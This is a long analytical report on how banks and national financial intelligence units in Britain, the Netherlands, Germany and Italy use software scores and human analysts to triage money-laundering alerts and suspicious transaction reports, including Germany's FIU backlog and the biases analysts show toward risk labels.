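An analyst who doubts a software alert and believes a colleague is judging those odds correctly, so this doubt should not be called algorithm aversion. But nobody at Bank X knew whether it made analysts stop looking too soon and miss the one good alert in a thousand, because the bank counted an alert as good only when an analyst upheld it. If tired analysts dismissed some good alerts, the software's measured success rate fell, which gave them one more reason to distrust it.

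Poor alerts had made Bank X's analysts quicker to dismiss cases, but a money laundering reporting officer, apparently at a different bank, told Demetis that "we pass on almost every case that is generated by the software". This officer argued that the authorities should do the judging because a bank cannot see a customer's accounts elsewhere or the customer's tax records. This practice is close to defensive reporting.

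Analysts' attitudes at Bank X and the European bank may have differed because of the software's effect on their workload. At Bank X it created nearly all the pointless work, while the European bank's model removed some. If so, analysts' attitudes to a score are better evidence of the state of the queue than of how well they use the score. However, this comparison covers only two banks, some fifteen years apart, so it is weak evidence.

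### From one in a thousand to one in five

Bank X did eventually improve its alerts, and Demetis gives the share that analysts upheld at each stage.

| What the bank did | Alerts upheld by analysts |
|---|---|
| Switched on 7 or 8 ready-made rules | under 0.1% |
| Adjusted those rules for two years | 1.42% |
| Concentrated on 14 of 99 types of transaction | 5–7% |
| Added data from the marketing department | 17.3% |
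| Gave every customer a risk score | 20–23% |

In the third stage, the bank plotted the transactions of customers whom reliable branch staff had reported. It had expected suspicious activity to be spread across many types of transaction, but cash alone made up about 60%. The bank could then focus the software on the patterns that staff had noticed first.

The largest gain came from a database that the marketing department used to sell loans and credit cards. It described neighbourhoods by income, occupation and property values, so the software could now detect customers who lived in a poor area but had transactions typical of a rich one. The reporting officer had trouble explaining the idea to the marketing team until somebody asked them how they would market a product to a money launderer.

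For the last stage, the bank used ten years of its own reports to calculate risk weights on a scale from 0 to 5. The weights were 1.52 for men and 0.62 for women, and 2.7 for non-residents and 1.0 for residents. Analysts could look up any customer's total while reviewing an alert. They then added their own rating of low, medium or high, and the case system combined this rating with the total.

Some of this final gain may be illusory because, as at OCBC, the analysts could see a risk score when they judged the alerts. The bank was also reassured to find that 10% of its customers, selected by their characteristics, accounted for half of all its reports. But it should have expected a good fit, because it had calculated the weights from those same reports.

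The earlier gains are too large to explain in this way. Going from one good alert in a thousand to one in six must have spared the analysts a lot of useless reading. However, the figures don't measure recall. By concentrating on 14 types of transaction, the bank accepted that it might miss launderers who used the other 85, a risk Demetis acknowledges.

### How an alert becomes a suspicion

Bank X treated an upheld alert as the detection of a money launderer, but *Banks as security actors* (Bosma, 2022), a doctoral thesis on how banks look for terrorist financing, describes a less definite outcome. Bosma spent three months at a large Dutch bank in 2018 and recorded 28 interviews over the course of the research. At the bank, Bosma mostly sat with security and compliance staff, joined their meetings and read internal guidance. Bosma also spent one day beside an analyst who handled alerts.

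The analyst received the customer's name, the rule that had triggered the alert, the transactions behind it and any findings from earlier reviews of the customer. For a company, she went through the incoming and outgoing payments, then checked the address on Google Street View to see whether a business could plausibly operate there. She also compared the directors in the bank's records with those in the official company register. In one account, she noticed that there were no regular expenses and recognised a known laundering pattern.

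The analyst told Bosma that she tried to imagine whether she would have arranged the payments that way in the customer's place. Other staff spoke of a "sixth sense" or of looking for "a logical story". Analysts in this department closed about 75% of alerts themselves and needed an explanation from the customer for the rest, though Bosma warns that these shares are probably not typical.

Bosma mainly argues that analysts and software produce a suspicion together, in steps. When a customer joins, staff put her in a group with an expected pattern of behaviour. A technical team chooses the rules and thresholds, and the software compares her payments with them. An analyst then decides whether the payments have an innocent explanation. The technical team gets the results and may adjust the thresholds, which changes who the software flags later. At every step, someone has to decide what "unusual"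 means for a case that the written rules did not foresee.

Whether the café owner's cash came from crime is a question of fact, whatever analysts decide. A score trained on the outcome of these steps can therefore closely match analysts' decisions and still be wrong about customers.

The bank's attempts to find people leaving to fight in Syria show how many irrelevant results each step has to filter out. One intelligence analyst tried simple searches, such as for cash withdrawals in southern Turkey, and got between 20,000 and 22,000 hits, of which two were worth reporting. The monitoring team also tested a terrorist financing rule from its software supplier twice, but gave up because it produced thousands of useless alerts.

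One bank then tried machine learning. It had only a few dozen known or suspected cases, too few to train a model, so the team added everyone within two transactions of those people over six months and anyone living at the same address. Once a month, a data scientist ran the model and an intelligence analyst reviewed the accounts it flagged. A second reviewer checked each report before it went to the Dutch national FIU.

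The bank judged the model by the number of reports filed in a month, which counted suspicions rather than confirmed links to terrorism. The model did better than the rules on that measure. But the bank dropped that version of the model after consulting privacy experts and the national data protection authority, because it concluded that its method of narrowing down the results broke the rules on sensitive personal data.

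An error in the input data can also go uncorrected at every step. In 2014 HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that it would close the mosque's account. HSBC used World-Check, a commercial database of high-risk names, which listed the mosque under terrorism because an extremist preacher had once run it, though he had left years before. Thomson Reuters, which then owned the database, paid damages in 2017 and admitted that the mosque's profile contained a false allegation. Bosma relies on public records for this account, so it is unclear how much weight HSBC's staff gave the entry. HSBC said the closure came from a general review of its business and had nothing to do with religion.

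### What analysts know and the model does not

Staff at all three banks thought people could see things that the software could not. An investigator at the European bank said that manual review gave a broader picture of the customer, including where she lived and which shops she used. Bosma's analyst could check Street View and the company register. Bank X could draw on its branch staff, although that advantage shrinks as customers move to online banking.

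These claims are plausible, but the investigator at the European bank was only guessing at what the model used. The gap also depends on decisions that a bank can change. Bank X's software had no neighbourhood data until the reporting officer talked to the marketing department. Some of what "only an analyst can know" may be data that nobody has connected to the software yet.

There is also information that neither of them has. Several times during Bosma's day of observation, the trail ended because the money had come from or through an account at another bank, and a more experienced analyst would have got no further.

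Having more context does not guarantee a fairer judgement either. Bosma points out that analysts' ideas of what is unusual depend on their own experience, expertise and cultural background. Amicelle and Iafolla (2018) studied suspicion and surveillance in Canadian financial policing in *Suspicion-in-the-making*. In the University of Waterloo's *Bank customers' financial activities being heavily policed*, Iafolla criticises the reporting system for not allowing "proper consideration to be given to people's real-life experiences and contexts". That criticism applies to the whole system, including the people in it. An analyst with a thousand alerts to read may have access to a customer's context but not have time to consider it.

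A bank's commercial staff are outside the review team, but they often know the customer best and can use that knowledge to stop an inquiry, even if the score and the analyst both suggest suspicion. Bosma's analyst usually had to go through a relationship manager to put questions to a business. If the manager thought there was nothing to worry about, the process typically ended. The analyst complained that these colleagues cared mainly about the bank's business and did not like asking such questions.

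### Reasons, for whom?

Analysts at the European bank wrote a comment whenever they closed an alert, but the software left only a score. The lack of a comment caused trouble later, when auditors asked about a closure or an investigator was building a larger case from several alerts on one customer. Suppose the café owner had triggered two earlier alerts, and the software had closed both. The next analyst would find two low scores and have to start again, whereas a colleague's comment might have explained that she had sold a van for cash.

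The bank's data scientists could not easily explain the model to investigators. One doubted that anybody could fully say why the model closed some alerts and not others. Another said the team had an explanation that would suit auditors but be of no use to investigators. Developers worked with measures of accuracy and error, while investigators thought in terms of customers and business rules. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest either hiding the score from investigators or adding reasons that make sense in their work.

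Some Dutch banks had already chosen to show analysts the reasons for an alert. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) held 13 interviews with 21 employees of three banks and two supervisory authorities. Two of the banks described their systems for detecting money laundering. One used SHAP, a standard method that divides a score among its inputs, to show investigators which features had contributed most to a flag. The other also gave analysts the most relevant features, and had a separate group judge the model's quality. The second bank said its models produced fewer false alarms and fewer misses than the old rules, but gave no figures.

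The banks thought investigators most needed an explanation, but the researchers chose interviewees for their technical or supervisory expertise (developers, model owners, risk and compliance officers). The study is therefore good evidence of what banks put on the analyst's screen, but it provides little evidence of whether analysts read it, understand it or make better decisions because of it.

In the same study, staff using a mortgage system saw a traffic-light colour for each mortgage, but the bank deliberately showed them little about how the model had produced it because it feared they might game the system. Analysts who review alerts have less obvious reason to do this, but one under pressure who knew exactly what raises a score could write up a file to match.

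Kuiper and colleagues' main finding is that supervisors want a wider range of explanation than banks think necessary. They gave both groups a list of ten kinds of information, such as the training data, the model's accuracy and the people accountable for it. For systems that detect money laundering, the supervisors considered all ten relevant. One bank agreed on nine and partly on the tenth, while the other accepted only four. Only two banks answered, so this looks as much like a disagreement between them as one between banks and supervisors.

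### Working against the clock

Time pressure recurs throughout the studies from inside banks. Investigators at the European bank had to finish each list of alerts within a set period, early enough to leave time for a fuller investigation if needed. Planners monitored each person's output. The second design was meant to speed up the work, but planners feared that puzzling over unexplained scores would slow it down.

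At the bank Bosma studied, staff talked about "clicking away false positives", and colleagues in the more specialised teams considered alert handling "mind-numbing". The technical team knew its thresholds were part of the problem, but it preferred too many alerts to too few because society would not forgive a missed terrorist.

Demetis suggests designing the software around the analysts' limits. A bank could set its rules to never produce more alerts than the team can read, and rotate people between software alerts and the more rewarding referrals from branches. It could also estimate how demoralised an analyst is likely to be after a long run of false alarms, and send that person something more promising. Bank X had not tried this last idea, which would need care because analysts who learned that a good case tends to follow a dull stretch could start judging cases by their place in the queue.

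Neither Demetis nor Gerlings and Constantiou report how long analysts spent on alerts with different scores. Case systems commonly record when somebody opens and closes a file, so this might be the easiest missing information to collect. Time spent would be only a rough measure of care, since an experienced analyst can be both quick and thorough.

### What banks let researchers see

Arranging Bosma's access to the bank took about a year of meetings. The bank worried about bad publicity, its legal duties to customers and readers mistaking one employee's opinion for the bank's position. Bosma promised to keep the bank and its staff anonymous, and later sent the bank chapters so it could check that the promise had been kept. Some employees remained wary, and one said Bosma was "writing up way too much".

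The arrangement affected what Bosma could learn. The managers who gave Bosma access wanted outsiders to understand the difficult position banks are in, and the thesis is strongest on those difficulties. It covers routine alert work in much less detail. On the one day of observation, the analyst switched between programs too fast for Bosma to follow each choice, and had to keep stopping to answer questions. Bosma acknowledges this, and also acknowledges coming to feel closer to the concerns of people at the bank than to those of colleagues at the university.

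Demetis saw more numbers, but could not publish the bank's thresholds or its full customer profile. The project team later tried to compare success rates across banks in the City of London, but every bank it approached refused, fearing that a leaked low success rate would damage its reputation or attract launderers. Published rates may therefore come disproportionately from banks that, like Bank X, had an improvement to report.

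| Where | Fieldwork | Contact with analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Bank X, Britain | About 2.5 years, probably from the mid-2000s | Interviews and visits |
| Large Dutch bank | Three months in 2018 | One day beside an analyst, plus interviews and conversations |
| European bank | 2020 and 2021 | Interviews, with observation mainly of the project team |
| Three Dutch banks, two supervisors | Interviews published in 2021 | None reported |

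Researchers with close ties to the industry have easier access but may hear more careful answers. One of Kuiper's co-authors worked at the Dutch central bank, which supervises banks, although two university researchers conducted the interviews. Interviewees also checked and added to the written reports, which catches mistakes but also lets them tidy up what they said.

Because the banks are anonymous, it is hard to know how many these studies cover. The Netherlands has only a few banks of the size that Kuiper and colleagues describe, so the bank Bosma studied may well be one of their three. The unnamed European bank could be another. If so, the studies might agree partly because they describe practices at the same bank. None of the fieldwork is recent enough to describe analysts reading a language model's summary of an alert, as some now do.

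## How do national financial intelligence units filter and rate reports?

Someone at a bank has already reviewed the activity behind every STR that reaches a national FIU and found it suspicious, so the FIU's queue should contain fewer plain false alarms than a bank's. But the queue is still too long for anyone to read closely. Mistakes are also harder to notice, because when the FIU passes over a report, the bank assumes its own duty is done and the police may never hear of the customer.

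Germany is the best-documented example because a backlog of nearly 290,000 reports led to a long parliamentary dispute about what the software had been doing.

### Eleven kinds of risk

Germany's national FIU is part of the customs service. It used to handle reports in the order they arrived, which became harder as their number grew from 77,252 in 2018 to 114,914 in 2019, according to its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*. From January 2020 it selected reports by risk instead.

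The law firm Freshfields described the method in 2022. The unit had named 11 high-risk areas, including property, trade-based money laundering, and cash payments for expensive goods, and later added COVID-19 subsidy fraud. Reports that seemed to belong to one of these areas went to an analyst. The others went into an "information pool", where software checked them against new reports for links. Analysts could also send reports there if they found too little in them.

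Analysts can therefore reconsider a report in the pool, which often doesn't happen with an alert that a bank's software has closed. In February 2024 a German bank reported a customer whom the authorities were already investigating for tax evasion. Analysts at the national FIU had nothing to add and did not pass the report on. In July a tax office forwarded an anonymous tip about a cryptocurrency network, with internal documents and chat messages. The analysts connected it to the February report and to more than a dozen others about the same group of people. They traced 44 bank accounts and eight accounts at crypto exchanges to the main suspect, and found that several German states had been running separate investigations that nobody had linked.

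That is a good result, but it depended on an informant's tip, without which the February report might have stayed where it was. Police can also search the unit's data themselves, and 12 authorities had connected to it by April 2023. This helps officers who already have a name to search for, but not those who don't yet know there is anything to investigate.

### The backlog that was not supposed to exist

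In September 2021 Olaf Scholz, then finance minister, told the German parliament's finance committee that the national FIU no longer had a backlog. The unit's management repeated this in February 2022. According to Freshfields, the FIU's head, Christof Schulte, gave much of the credit to risk-based selection and an AI system called FIU Analytics.

In October 2022 Germany's finance ministry told the committee that 100,963 reports remained unfinished, although the financial intelligence unit had classified them as relevant to risk. In February 2023 the ministry reported another 188,860 whose final status was unclear. These figures appear in *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, the federal government's April 2023 reply to questions from the main opposition group, the CDU/CSU. The total of 289,823 is more than a third of the reports the unit received from 2020 to 2022.

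The 100,963 reports had passed the selection and were waiting for someone to complete the work. The software may have sped up sorting, but the unit did not have enough analysts to deal with the selected reports. The unit's outside consultants recommended a temporary increase in staff as one of their immediate measures.

The finance ministry says it could not have known about the backlog. The unit had regularly told it that reports selected as valuable went straight into in-depth analysis, which would have meant there was no queue. The number of completed reports also looked normal. Before 2020, the unit counted every unfinished report as work in progress, so a backlog showed up in the total. After the filter was introduced, an unread report could be either waiting for an analyst or left in the pool as intended, and the ministry could not tell which from the number of completed reports.

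The government planned to clear the backlog by May 2023 with help from other customs staff, but intended to have only 58,288 of the reports, about 20%, analysed in depth. The unit had already classified 100,963 reports as relevant to risk, so at least 42,675 of those would not get an in-depth analysis. The unit must therefore have applied a second selection to reports that had passed the earlier one. The government did not publish the criteria for this second selection, so an outsider cannot tell whether they corrected a filter that had selected too much or simply made the work fit the available staff.

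In November 2022 the unit introduced a "two-level model" for money-laundering reports, under which every report selected as valuable goes directly to final processing. A report is now either "directly in final processing" or "finished". This removes unclear statuses, but a report could still spend a year labelled "directly in final processing", so waiting times would be a better guide than these labels to whether a new backlog was forming.

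### Had the unit been using AI at all?

According to Freshfields, FIU Analytics gave each report a score from 0 to 100, and only high-scoring reports went to an analyst. The score of a report in the pool could rise when a related report arrived. The finance ministry said the system used a "controlled learning environment", which Freshfields took to mean that engineers had trained it on reports that people had already assigned to the 11 risk areas or to none of them.

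If so, the model learned to recognise topics rather than laundering. It could give a high score to a report about an innocent house purchase because the report fits the property category, and it would give a low score to a launderer whose method fitted none of the 11 areas. The score would be useful for finding reports on the unit's priorities, but it would not be a probability of crime.

The opposition CDU/CSU doubted that the system did even this. In an earlier answer, the government had said that the unit had used FIU Analytics since the end of 2020 and had built it directly into the analysis process. The CDU/CSU contrasted this with an evaluation of Germany by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which said that the software had only been in field trials since November 2020 and that the planned improvements to automatic filtering were not in place when its evaluators visited a year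 later.

The FATF also wrote that the unit's model for ranking risk relied on a keyword search. When the opposition asked whether the filters went beyond keywords, the government refused to answer, even in a classified document, because criminals might learn how to avoid detection. The government (Bundesregierung) denied any contradiction in a second reply, *Unbeantwortete und weitere offene Fragen zu Missständen bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, from June 2023. It said the FATF had reported only that the model relied on a keyword search, whereas the opposition had asked whether the filters did anything more. That distinction is logically correct, but the government still hasn't said whether the filters go beyond keywords.

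Whether a keyword filter picks out a report can depend on how the bank's analyst words it. Suppose a German bank had reported the café owner. A report that mentioned "payments to a furniture importer abroad" might match a keyword for laundering through trade, while one that described the same payments as "transfers to a supplier" might not. The wording could then determine whether the report reaches an analyst or goes into the pool.

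The other data in the reports were not much better. The government admitted that banks often filled mandatory fields with something other than the required information, so the reports went through but could not be analysed properly. As a result, the unit could not say how much money the backlog involved or how many of the reports concerned high-risk countries. Any model that used those fields would have had the same difficulty. Since March 2026 a German regulation has required more detailed fields and a uniform file format, and the system rejects reports with incomplete mandatory fields. This should reduce gaps, but it will do less about fields that contain the wrong information.

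Two further documents suggest that AI played little or no part in the selection. The PwC consultants recommended better filter criteria and the use of AI, which they would be unlikely to do if AI was already doing the filtering. Zimmermann and Hauer (2023), in *Bericht des Finanzausschusses*, set out the explanatory notes to a 2023 law for the finance committee. The notes describe the existing automatic filtering as "layout filters" that the unit had built itself, and class these as simple procedures, in contrast to complex data analysis.

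The CDU/CSU also argued, less convincingly, that the government's decision to create a legal basis for AI proved that the unit had not used any before. But it complained that the same law belatedly approved risk-based selection, which the unit had been practising since 2020 without a legal basis. By its own account, then, a new legal basis does not prove that a practice is new.

Most likely, FIU Analytics existed and ran on some reports, while simpler filters did most of the selecting. The government also refused to say how many reports the system had scored, a number that would have settled the matter. Either way, the claim that AI had cleared the backlog was wrong, because the backlog was still there.

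### What the 2023 law allows

The law, which the finance committee approved in October 2023, allows the national FIU to use automated data analysis to identify relevant reports. The software compares the details in a report with set criteria and with the unit's other data, which helps the unit decide which reports deserve in-depth analysis.

Parliament had to take account of a February 2023 ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court on police data analysis. The law therefore keeps some sensitive material out of the software, such as biometric data and information from phone tapping, covert online searches or undercover agents, though the unit rarely holds such material. The data protection commissioner can order changes after a serious breach, and a parliamentary body that meets in secret oversees the unit's work.

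The law allows self-learning systems unless they independently produce statements about how dangerous a person is. This limit may be hard to apply. A score of 90 for a report about a single customer formally rates the report, but an analyst could easily read it as a statement about the customer.

The government argued that the court's rules for the police applied only in part, because the national FIU does not search the data of people nobody suspects. Each report comes from a firm that has already seen grounds for suspicion. This argument is weaker for defensive reports, because the people named in them may have done little to attract suspicion.

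The CDU/CSU objected that risk-based selection would allow the unit to ignore signs of crime. It wanted to oblige officials to take up every case the risk system picked out, without delay. Such a duty would have addressed what went wrong with the 100,963 reports. But it would also have prevented analysts from setting aside a report the software had wrongly selected, at least until they had analysed it, and it would not have added any analysts. The committee's majority rejected the proposal.

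The Left party, which also voted against the bill, thought the software was a side issue and argued that the unit was "flying blind" because it lacked full access to police, customs and intelligence data. The governing parties partly agreed, and asked for police forces to supply more current data. A better score for a report will only partly make up for an analyst's inability to see that the customer is already under investigation.

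### Looking at what the filter passes over

The governing parties also asked the national FIU to keep monitoring how accurate its risk criteria were and to examine a random sample of the reports that the filter had not selected. The unit could then adjust the filter if some of those reports were relevant.

Reading a random sample of rejected reports is the right check, because it avoids the problem of selective labels. Suppose the filter rejects 200,000 reports a year, and 1% of them would have interested a prosecutor. Prosecutors would never see those 2,000 reports, but a random sample of 1,000 rejected reports should contain about ten. The sample has to be large enough to pick up rare cases, and the analysts who read it should not know that the filter rejected the reports, or they may expect to find nothing.

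The unit and law enforcement agencies had together reviewed how the filtering worked. According to the Left party, which opposed the bill, the review suggested that the unit had very probably overlooked a whole series of money laundering cases, possibly including some "really big fish". The party said the finance ministry had conceded this. The committee's report does not give the review's figures.

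The national FIU set the criteria for its new automated filter in December 2023, in consultation with law enforcement and the federal intelligence services, and evaluated the filter with these partners in May 2024. The unit has described the evaluation but gives no results, and does not say whether anyone examined a random sample of rejected reports. The partners could easily have judged whether the reports they received were useful, but to judge what they had missed, they would have needed to see some of the rejected reports, or to check whether people in their current cases had appeared in rejected reports.

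FIU Deutschland says that its technical tools strengthen human judgement rather than replace it, and that people still assess sensitive cases. That may well be true of the reports analysts see. For the reports they don't see, people exercise judgement mainly by choosing the filtering criteria, as they do when a bank closes alerts automatically.

One team of analysts in the unit, called the "Sharks", does not depend on the daily selection. Since June 2024 it has looked for networks and unusual patterns in the unit's data, and it can do so without waiting for a new report. If the team finds a network, the unit could count how many of the relevant reports its filter had originally rejected. This would take little work, but it would not replace a random sample, because the team looks for large and complex cases.

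### More reports and fewer analyses in 2025

In 2025 the German unit received 374,693 reports, 41% more than the year before, and sent 67,024 analyses to other authorities, 24% fewer. According to *FIU Annual Report 2025*, PayTechLaw's summary of the unit's latest report, the unit says it sent fewer because it has refined its risk-based approach and is concentrating on cases with a higher potential risk, which take longer to analyse but should be more useful to investigators. The unit could also be missing more suspicious cases, which would fit the same figures.

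| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 322,590 | 265,708 | 374,693 |
| Analyses sent on | 81,550 | 87,731 | 67,024 |
| Analyses per 100 reports | 25 | 33 | 18 |
| Responses from prosecutors | 34,502 | 41,821 | 41,743 |
| Responses reporting charges or court decisions | 1,354 | 1,625 | 1,669 |

One analysis can combine several reports, so the number of analyses per 100 reports is not the share of reports that the unit passed on. About 16% of the reports in 2025 added information to a case the unit already knew, and many of these may not have needed their own analysis.

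Digital banks account for roughly two-thirds of the growth in reports. Their share of the total rose from 13% to 29%, or 108,158 reports. The fall in analyses would need another explanation even if many of these reports were of little value. If all 109,000 additional reports had been worthless, and the unit had treated the others as it did in 2024, it would still have sent on about 88,000 analyses, but it sent on nearly 21,000 fewer. It must have become more selective, combined more reports in each analysis, or had less time for analysis because it had more reports to sort.

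The unit could also be focusing better while missing more cases. To produce as many useful analyses as in 2024, it would need the share that prove useful to rise by about 31%, for example from 4% to 5.2%. If the share rose only to 4.8%, the average analysis would be clearly better, but investigators would still receive fewer useful ones.

Prosecutors' responses do not show an improvement of that size. In each of the three years, about 4% of the responses reported charges or court decisions, and nearly all the others reported that prosecutors had dropped the case. But many of the 2025 responses probably concern analyses from earlier years, so it is too soon to see the effect of a change in selection. The unit also points out that its information can help authorities pursue the crime that produced the money, even if the laundering case fails.

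The best evidence for better focus is the rise in the unit's orders to temporarily stop a transaction, from 50 in 2024 to 106 in 2025. Tips from abroad led to 37 of these orders in 2024 and 55 in 2025, so the number without a foreign tip rose from 13 to 51. However, a single investigation can lead to many orders, as happened in 2023. The value of the stopped transactions rose from €18.8 million to €751.8 million, but this is less informative because one case accounts for €585 million.

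PayTechLaw points to a credit card fraud that affected more than 4.3 million cardholders and caused losses of over €300 million. It went on for years even though banks and other firms had filed several hundred reports connected with it. The case shows that relevant reports can accumulate without anybody seeing the larger scheme, and that counting analyses would not reveal the problem. It does not show that the 2025 filter is worse than earlier ones.

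The unit's explanation is possible but unproven on this evidence. It would be more convincing if the unit published what its analysts found in a random sample of the reports the filter did not select, as the governing parties requested in 2023.

### Italy's ratings and the police

Italy's national FIU, the UIF, is part of the country's central bank. A bank that files a report states how risky it considers the case. The UIF's software then calculates a rating from the report and other information in its database. After examining the case, analysts can confirm or change this rating, since a formula may miss something that is clear from the bank's description. The UIF sends the final rating to the financial police with the report.

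The UIF therefore uses the rating to help decide what to examine first and to tell the police what it thinks of the case.

In 2024 and 2025 the financial police gave about 44,400 positive responses to reports, and 83.6% of these concerned reports rated high or medium-high. This share does not by itself show that the ratings predict which reports will be useful. If the police pay more attention to highly rated reports, they will find more useful ones among them even when the rating contains no information.

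Suppose the police receive 100,000 reports, and 30% of those in every rating band would prove useful if somebody looked into them. The police look into 70% of the highly rated reports and 20% of the others.

| Rating | Reports | Looked into | Positive responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or medium-high | 60,000 | 42,000 | 12,600 |
| Lower | 40,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |

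Here 84% of the positive responses concern highly rated reports, almost exactly the Italian figure, even though the rating is worthless. The percentage could also be the same if the police looked into every report and the UIF had rated 84% of them high or medium-high.

Comparing the share of positive responses among the reports that police looked into in each band would be more informative. In the example, that share is 30% in both bands, which shows that the rating is useless. Even this comparison could mislead, because officers may search harder when they expect to find something, or look into only the most promising of the lower-rated reports. A fairer test would have officers examine a random selection of reports from every band without seeing the ratings.

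The Italian ratings may still be good, since police officers who kept finding nothing in highly rated reports would presumably stop giving them priority. But the 83.6% could reflect good ratings, the ratings' influence on which reports the police read, or both. This would matter if the UIF used police responses to train a new model, because its predictions would depend partly on which reports the police had chosen to read and not just on which were useful.

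Analysts' changes to the ratings also make it harder to assess the software. If an analyst raises a medium rating to high and the police later find the report useful, the analyst deserves the credit, but counting by final ratings would also credit the software. To separate the analysts' contribution from the software's, the UIF would have to compare outcomes with both the original and final ratings.

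### Dutch matching with police records

In the Netherlands, police interest affects which transactions the national FIU declares suspicious. Dutch banks report unusual transactions to the FIU, which releases those it declares suspicious to investigators. Its analysts can make that decision after their own inquiries or a request from investigators. The unit also uses software to compare the reports with an index of people who appear in current police investigations, and a match can lead it to declare a transaction suspicious.

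This kind of matching is easy to explain and quickly gets information to someone who can use it. It would help with the café owner if the police were already investigating her. If they had never heard of her, there would be nothing to match, and an analyst would have to notice the report. Even if the police used most of the matched reports, that would again be weak evidence about the unmatched ones, because the unit selected the matched reports for their connection to an existing investigation.

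## When do analysts rely too much or too little on a score?

An analyst can rely too much on one score and too little on another in the same afternoon. She relies too much if she follows a score when evidence available to her would have shown it was wrong, and too little if she sets aside a score that would have led her to the right decision.

Suppose the invented bank labels its 6,000 lowest-scoring alerts each month "low" and the other 4,000 "high", and 60 of the "low" alerts are reportable. Analysts who catch 80% of reportable alerts without the label find 48 of the 60. If seeing the label cuts their catch rate to 50%, they find 30. Both rates are invented, and no bank appears to have published real ones. At €5,000 a miss, the 18 additional misses cost €90,000, which is more than the €60,000 the bank would save if the label halved the time analysts spend on each of these alerts.

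### How a low label can mislead

Automation bias is the best-known risk. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It distinguishes errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice without checking it, from errors of omission, where people fail to act because software did not alert them. Reporting an innocent customer because of a high score is an error of commission. Closing an alert on a launderer because of a low score is more like an error of omission, and it is harder to discover.

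Romeo and Conti note that people trust software more than they should when its output is hard to check. An analyst can compare the café owner's cash deposits with those of similar cafés in a few minutes. Finding out who owns the furniture importer may take an hour and a search of a foreign company register, so the analyst will probably be more inclined to trust a low label too much there. Putting the relevant records on one screen should reduce this overreliance.

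Accurate software can make over-reliance worse, because people stop checking it. At the invented bank, 99 of every 100 alerts labelled low are harmless, so an analyst who checks them carefully almost always finds nothing wrong.

Complacency, a lapse of attention closely related to automation bias, occurs when busy people stop watching for the software's mistakes and focus on other tasks. Romeo and Conti treat the two as the same, but the difference matters to managers because complacency should rise and fall with workload. If analysts miss more cases labelled low in the busiest part of the month, a shorter queue would help. It would help less with analysts who have time to look but believe the label.

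Anchoring affects even analysts who read the file. People who see a number first tend to keep their own judgement too close to it, even after examining other evidence. Six cash deposits in a month may look like a good summer at a café if the alert is labelled low risk, but like criminal money arriving in instalments if it is labelled high risk. The effect should be strongest when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is in this work.

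The evidence suggests that having analysts make a first judgement before they see the label may do little to prevent anchoring. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) discusses an online experiment in which people judged whether defendants would be arrested again. Accuracy, false alarms and misses did not clearly differ between the condition designed to produce anchoring and the one designed to avoid it. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, found that controlling the order of case information did not protect criminal risk assessments from contextual bias. An alert file also contains other anchors, such as the rule that fired and colleagues' notes on earlier alerts, so hiding the label would remove only one of them.

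Training may help. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues report an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country, in which training made the analysts less likely to favour evidence that fitted what they already believed. But these analysts forecast threats such as wars and pandemics, and it is unclear whether the benefit would last through a day of clearing alerts.

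### Nineteen false alarms for every real case

Even without a score, analysts at the invented bank can expect to close 19 alerts for each one they report. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites an estimate that false positives take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours. The estimate comes from Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software to these teams. After many false alarms, people tend to respond more slowly or less carefully to the next one, which is known as alert fatigue. This may be why Bank X's analysts became quicker to dismiss anything the software raised. Hundreds of near-identical alerts from one rule should make fatigue worse. A triage model that removes many false alarms should reduce it, but could also make analysts more prone to automation bias.

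People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they aren't tired. This prevalence effect is best known from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. It occurs partly because searchers who seldom find anything give up sooner.

Sorting alerts by score can strengthen this effect. An analyst who reads 30 alerts a day from the bank's mixed queue will see a reportable one on most days, while a colleague who gets only alerts labelled low will see one about every three days. The bank could mix some high-scoring alerts into the colleague's queue, which would work best if it also hid the labels.

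An analyst who wants stronger evidence before she reports a customer labelled low is not necessarily biased. Suppose a pattern of transfers is ten times as common among reportable alerts as among others. If 11% of alerts labelled high are reportable, finding the pattern in one raises the probability to about 55%. If only 1% of alerts labelled low are reportable, the same pattern raises it to about 9%. She is right to consider the customer labelled low less suspicious, but she would be wrong to close the alert without looking further, because a 9% chance of a €5,000 loss is an expected loss of about €450.

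This calculation assumes that the model did not use the transfers to produce its score. If it did, an analyst who treats them as new evidence counts them twice and will think both customers more suspicious than they are. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know what went into the score.

### Why analysts also reject good scores

Algorithm aversion often starts with a visible mistake. Romeo and Conti note that failures, particularly the first, can greatly reduce people's trust in software. Roos (2025), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, repeats a claim that people are 25% less likely to rely on a system after seeing it make one error, even if it performs better than a human. Roos took the figure from a review that cites an earlier experiment, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

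When a high-labelled alert concerns an innocent customer, the analyst usually finds a harmless explanation the same day. At the invented bank, 89% of high-labelled alerts should be of this kind. If she closes a launderer's low-labelled alert, she will probably never find out. She therefore learns from experience to distrust high labels and trust low ones. Telling analysts how often each label is right should help, because somebody who expects one good case in every nine high-labelled alerts will not regard the other eight as failures.

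It is unclear how long such distrust lasts in a bank. Diaz, Alsadoon and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI-Driven AML Systems* and found few studies of how anti-money-laundering staff work with AI or regain trust in it after it makes errors.

Analysts may also follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. An analyst might accept a high score on a foreign student's account but look for an innocent explanation when a dentist's account gets the same score. This should be more likely when the file contains little else about the customer. Hiding names and nationalities would weaken the effect, but analysts often need both to make sense of payments abroad.

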